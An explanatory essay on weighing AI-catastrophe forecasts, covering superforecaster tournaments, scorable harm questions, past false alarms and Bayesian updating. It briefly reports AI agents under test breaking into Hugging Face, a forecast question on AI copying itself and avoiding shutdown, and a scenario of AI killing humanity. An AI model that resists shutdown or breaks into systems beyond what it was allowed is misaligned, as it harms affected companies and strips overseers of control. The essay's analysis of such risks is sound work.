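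In a test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for accurate forecasts, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

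However, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, participants were predicting the answers of a separate expert panel that was not trying to predict theirs. The test also used short-range questions, on which superforecasters had already proved their skill. Nobody has shown that matching superforecasters' answers leads to accurate answers about 2100.

In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth on this skill put the risk by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood opposing arguments better. But people with typical views can predict a group's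 median by assuming that others think as they do. Superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that many of them had discussed forecasts together before. These results are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

### Choosing nearer questions that could change minds

Researchers can also avoid waiting until 2100 by finding questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks looking for such questions with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half skeptical. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse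 from which humanity would not recover.

The institute gives a hypothetical example of a useful question. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. The skeptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, those two figures average 1%, as they should. A question whose answer would leave the estimate at 1% either way would not help settle the dispute, however accurately people could forecast it.

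One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical skeptic. This figure averages over both possible answers, and a clear demonstration of such abilities could move some people much further.

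Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities were poor questions for this purpose. Both sides already expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The rapid progress since 2023 may therefore have settled less of the argument than either side's supporters think.

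### A harm forecast that can be scored

One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel survey is about harm itself and could resolve well before 2100. Between May 19 and June 10, the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

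Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62%, this implies roughly a 31% chance of an event by then. If none has happened by the end of 2035, someone who held both views should lower their estimate of the chance of one by 2050 to about 45%.

Judges will need a clear rule for deciding when AI has caused an event, since an infrastructure failure can have several causes. Even with such a rule, this question will do little to show whether experts or superforecasters are better at predicting harm, because their forecasts are so close. An event by 2050 would favor the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.13 to 1, and no event would favor the experts by 1.27 to 1. The question would better distinguish the experts from the public, since an event would favor the experts by about 1.8 to 1 and no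 event would favor the public by about 1.7 to 1. A useful record on harm would need many such questions, preferably with earlier deadlines and about different kinds of harm, so that one surprise doesn't decide them all.

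## Deciding what past alarms say about present risk

Many people doubt warnings about AI because earlier predictions of disaster did not come true. The political scientist John Mueller gives a century of examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, Britain's prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists similar alarms, including ones about pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

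Mueller thinks that AI is the latest subject of the same habit and that today's alarmists hedge more than Morgenthau did. If humanity is still here in ten years, he jokes, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were 90% right. They would be wrong, because a decade without extinction slightly favors lower forecasts over theirs. Mueller's main point, which doesn't depend on the joke, is that people have some reason to doubt the next alarm about the end of civilization if all the earlier ones were false.

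Other critics point to AI's own short history. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, said while moderating the panel discussion in The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024) that people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that three years after a famous call to pause AI development, "humans are still around". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, wants much more work on AI safety but fears that exaggerated warnings will leave nobody listening when AI as capable as humans arrives.

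### What people actually warned about

A warning can't count as a false alarm until the predicted harm should have happened. Many of the AI warnings that critics cite were about harms less severe than the end of the world, or had no date attached.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not contain those words. In it, OpenAI warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It also said it was not sure that withholding the full version was the right decision.

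OpenAI released the full model nine months later. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat. It also said outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. As far as anyone could tell, the warning about spam and fake news was a false alarm over those nine months. Some critics had a better complaint that didn't depend on the outcome. EFF, a digital rights group, objected in 2019 that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

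The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization, but they gave no probability or date for it, so three years of survival can't prove them wrong. But because companies didn't pause, those years do count against anyone who expected the next few models to be deadly.

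Critics also cite proposals to regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed tiered rules for the European Union. One tier, for models that could threaten humanity's survival if seriously misaligned, began at 10²³ computing operations in training, a level that models already in public use had passed. Some AI safety groups backed rules that would have outlawed the open release of existing models. The United States and the European Union later adopted thresholds at least a hundred times higher than 10²³, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes.

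A threshold isn't a forecast that every model above it will cause a disaster, just as a speed limit isn't a forecast that every faster car will crash. But if models far above the threshold prove harmless, whoever set it probably misjudged where the danger begins.

In late 2024 a writer sympathetic to AI warnings asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody supplied a clear one. The closest was an unconfirmed report that a protest group had once said any model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction. The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers leaned toward one side of the debate. But critics have not offered much better evidence. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls such predictions wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's complaint in that passage is that the forecasters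 failed to foresee how the US government would behave, so it doesn't give an example of a predicted catastrophe that failed to occur.

Several well-known predictions are not yet due. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043. The *AI 2027* scenario, whose early predictions have a mixed record, has AI killing most of humanity in 2030. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has given no date.

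Hinton made a clear mistake in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and a country that had taken his advice would be short of them. This is a fair reason to put less trust in Hinton's forecasts of how quickly AI will replace workers, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI smarter than humans would be dangerous.

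A warning without a date can't miss its deadline, but it may be hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize and so have a stake in the answer, criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that a theory can't be tested if it predicts only what superintelligent AI will do and nothing about earlier systems. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee how friendly today's chatbots would be and then said that their theory had allowed for it all along.

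One reader replied that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behavior only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be sound without present-day examples. This is a reasonable defense. Friendly chatbots don't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory if it makes them no less likely than rival theories do. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim much support from chatbots that misbehave unless their theory made misbehavior more likely. Critics also can't call a warning untestable and say that events have refuted it.

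### Whether someone prevented the harm

Acting on an alarm can prevent the harm it warned of. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers worked for years to fix this "Y2K" problem, at a cost usually estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A center backed by the United Nations tracked repairs worldwide, and the United States and Russia cooperated to stop faulty warning systems from setting off a nuclear launch. January 1, 2000 brought only minor failures, and many people decided there had never been much danger.

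Places that did few Y2K repairs offer a rough test of whether the repairs were needed. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States and also had few serious problems. Four months before the deadline, fewer than a third of American schools had finished repairing their most important systems, and schools also had little trouble. So some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But countries that started late could install corrected software that others had paid to develop, and some depended less on computers. Their experience can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the computer systems of banks and power grids.

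Mueller's cases raise the same problem. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that is true, some of the alarms on his list may have proved wrong because people took the danger seriously. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation. Famine is a similar case. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* mocks a 1964 magazine article for saying that the world had entered an age of famine. In the following years, farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new wheat and rice varieties that greatly increased their harvests.

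Anyone can claim that their warning prevented the harm it predicted, so the claim needs evidence that people took a precaution and, ideally, that results were worse where they didn't. Supporters of the pause letter can't make this claim, because no pause happened. OpenAI did delay releasing the full GPT-2, but other organizations released larger language models first, so the delay probably does little to explain why misuse was so rare.

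### Whether the warning was worth giving

The $200 million precaution against a $10 billion blackout was worth buying at any probability above 2%. If someone gives a warning each time the chance of such a loss is just over 2%, about 98% of the warnings will be followed by nothing, although all of them were justified. Listeners should therefore expect a long run of false alarms from a sensible person who warns about unlikely disasters that are cheap to prevent. The same run would discredit someone who had said each time that disaster was certain, as Morgenthau nearly did.

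The calculation changes if warnings have other costs. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of talk about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is enormously powerful and put in billions more. If a warning's side effects cost another $200 million, the threshold for the blackout rises to 4%. Marcus doesn't show how much of the investment the warnings caused, though, and investors also had reason to back companies whose products were improving quickly.

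The threshold also rises if the precaution might not work. The Internet Governance Project argues that a worldwide pause would fail because each government would have strong reasons to cheat and nobody could force a large country to comply. This is an objection to a pause as a remedy, and its strength doesn't depend on whether earlier alarms were wrong.

### How far to change the estimate

Even if a warning was worth giving, a listener has to decide how much to believe the next one. Suppose a listener thinks that 10 in every 100 new technologies are dangerous, and knows someone who warns against 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the safe ones. That person will give nine warnings about the 10 dangerous technologies and 45 about the 90 safe ones. Nine of the 54 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to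 16.7%.

| Warns about dangerous technologies | Warns about safe technologies | Estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 50% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

If someone warns equally often whether or not there is danger, their warning provides no information, and the estimate stays at 10%. False alarms can make a warning uninformative, but it becomes evidence of safety only if the person warns more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones.

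A list of failed alarms doesn't show which row of the table applies. Twenty false alarms would be a rate of 50% if there had been 40 safe technologies to warn about, but only 2% if there had been 1,000. Mueller and Palladium list the alarms but leave out the inventions that nobody expected to end civilization. Without a count of those inventions, a reader can't tell whether a new warning should raise the estimate slightly or to more than 80%.

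Reassurance works in the same way. If someone calls 95% of safe technologies safe, but also 80% of dangerous ones, their reassurance should lower a 10% estimate of danger only to 8.6%. Skeptics also have track records. In an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that the discussion of risk from human-level AI becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists, and that he saw no evidence of this outside menial work. Little more than a year later, AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, so by his own standard the discussion had become relevant, at least in mathematics.

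### Choosing comparable alarms

Past alarms can also lower an estimate if they form a good reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such alarms come true. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened s times in n comparable cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty alarms and no catastrophes give a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5%, that the next alarm comes true.

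The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that, before seeing any of them, every possible rate of catastrophe was equally likely. The 4.5% is already an estimate for cases in which somebody raised an alarm, so a reader shouldn't increase it because somebody has raised one about AI. Even so, it is more than twice the 2% at which a precaution costing a fiftieth of the loss becomes worth taking, so a reader could accept all twenty of a skeptic's cases and still take the precaution.

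The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included. One catastrophe among the twenty would double it to 9.1%. If only five of the alarms were comparable and none came true, the rule would give 14.3%. Several of Mueller's quotations, including Morgenthau's, are about another world war, so they are closer to one case than to several. Fears about Japan's economic rise have little in common with fears about a technology that might escape human control.

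At the panel Roose moderated, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once considered everything from trains to electricity to be the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers reasonably feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. But there is little sign that credible people expected either technology to end the world.

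Past alarm about coffee is an even weaker comparison, though people have used it to dismiss fears about AI. One mistaken fear shows only that people are sometimes mistaken. This fear may not have been mistaken either, since rulers worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

The Large Hadron Collider is a closer comparison, because in 2008 some people did warn that this particle accelerator would destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. The relevant experts examined the idea and agreed that there was no danger. With AI, many leading researchers are among those warning of disaster. They could still be wrong, but past fears that experts rejected are a poor guide to one that many experts share.

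Nuclear weapons are probably the best comparison on Mueller's list, since experts had good reason to think the weapons could kill a large part of humanity. Decades without nuclear war are evidence that people can live with a very dangerous technology, but weaker evidence that the danger was small, because governments worked hard to control the weapons and came close to war more than once.

The way people compile these lists also matters. Someone looking for failed alarms will leave out tobacco, leaded gasoline and the opioid OxyContin, all of which harmed many people before governments took the danger seriously enough. A list of neglected dangers could be just as one-sided. A fair count would choose the alarms before checking how they turned out. Even that wouldn't be enough for human extinction, because only survivors can count the alarms, so they will only find warnings of extinctions that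 didn't happen.

Two alarms from the same industry can also rest on very different evidence. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees a repeat of GPT-2, since Anthropic later added safeguards and released the model. But Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to do this, and it offered much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. According to The Decoder, the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor. Anyone who dismissed the warning because GPT-2 had proved harmless would have ignored the best evidence available.

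### Warnings that come partly true

Sorting alarms into true and false also hides the ones that were partly right. CSIS's series on mistaken panics includes a pundit's 2019 prediction of how many people the next pandemic would kill. However wrong that number was, a pandemic began within months and killed millions. People who expected the next war to wipe out European civilization were wrong, but the Second World War killed tens of millions of people in Europe. A reader who counts these warnings as simply false will underestimate how often alarms precede serious harm.

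In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who expect AI to escape human control can call an incident like this the start of what they warned about, and skeptics can reply that nobody died. Anyone who had predicted that AI agents would break into another company's computers deserves credit for that prediction, but a prediction of extinction alone has not yet been proved right.

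If an incident like this is twice as likely when AI is on course for a catastrophe as when it isn't, a 10% estimate of catastrophe should rise to about 18%. If careless security would have produced the same incident either way, the estimate should hardly move. Anyone who raises their estimate after an incident should also lower it when AI agents have had many chances to cause another and haven't. They should lower it less if companies have tightened security since the incident, because the tighter security may have prevented another, just as software repairs prevented some Y2K failures in January 2000.
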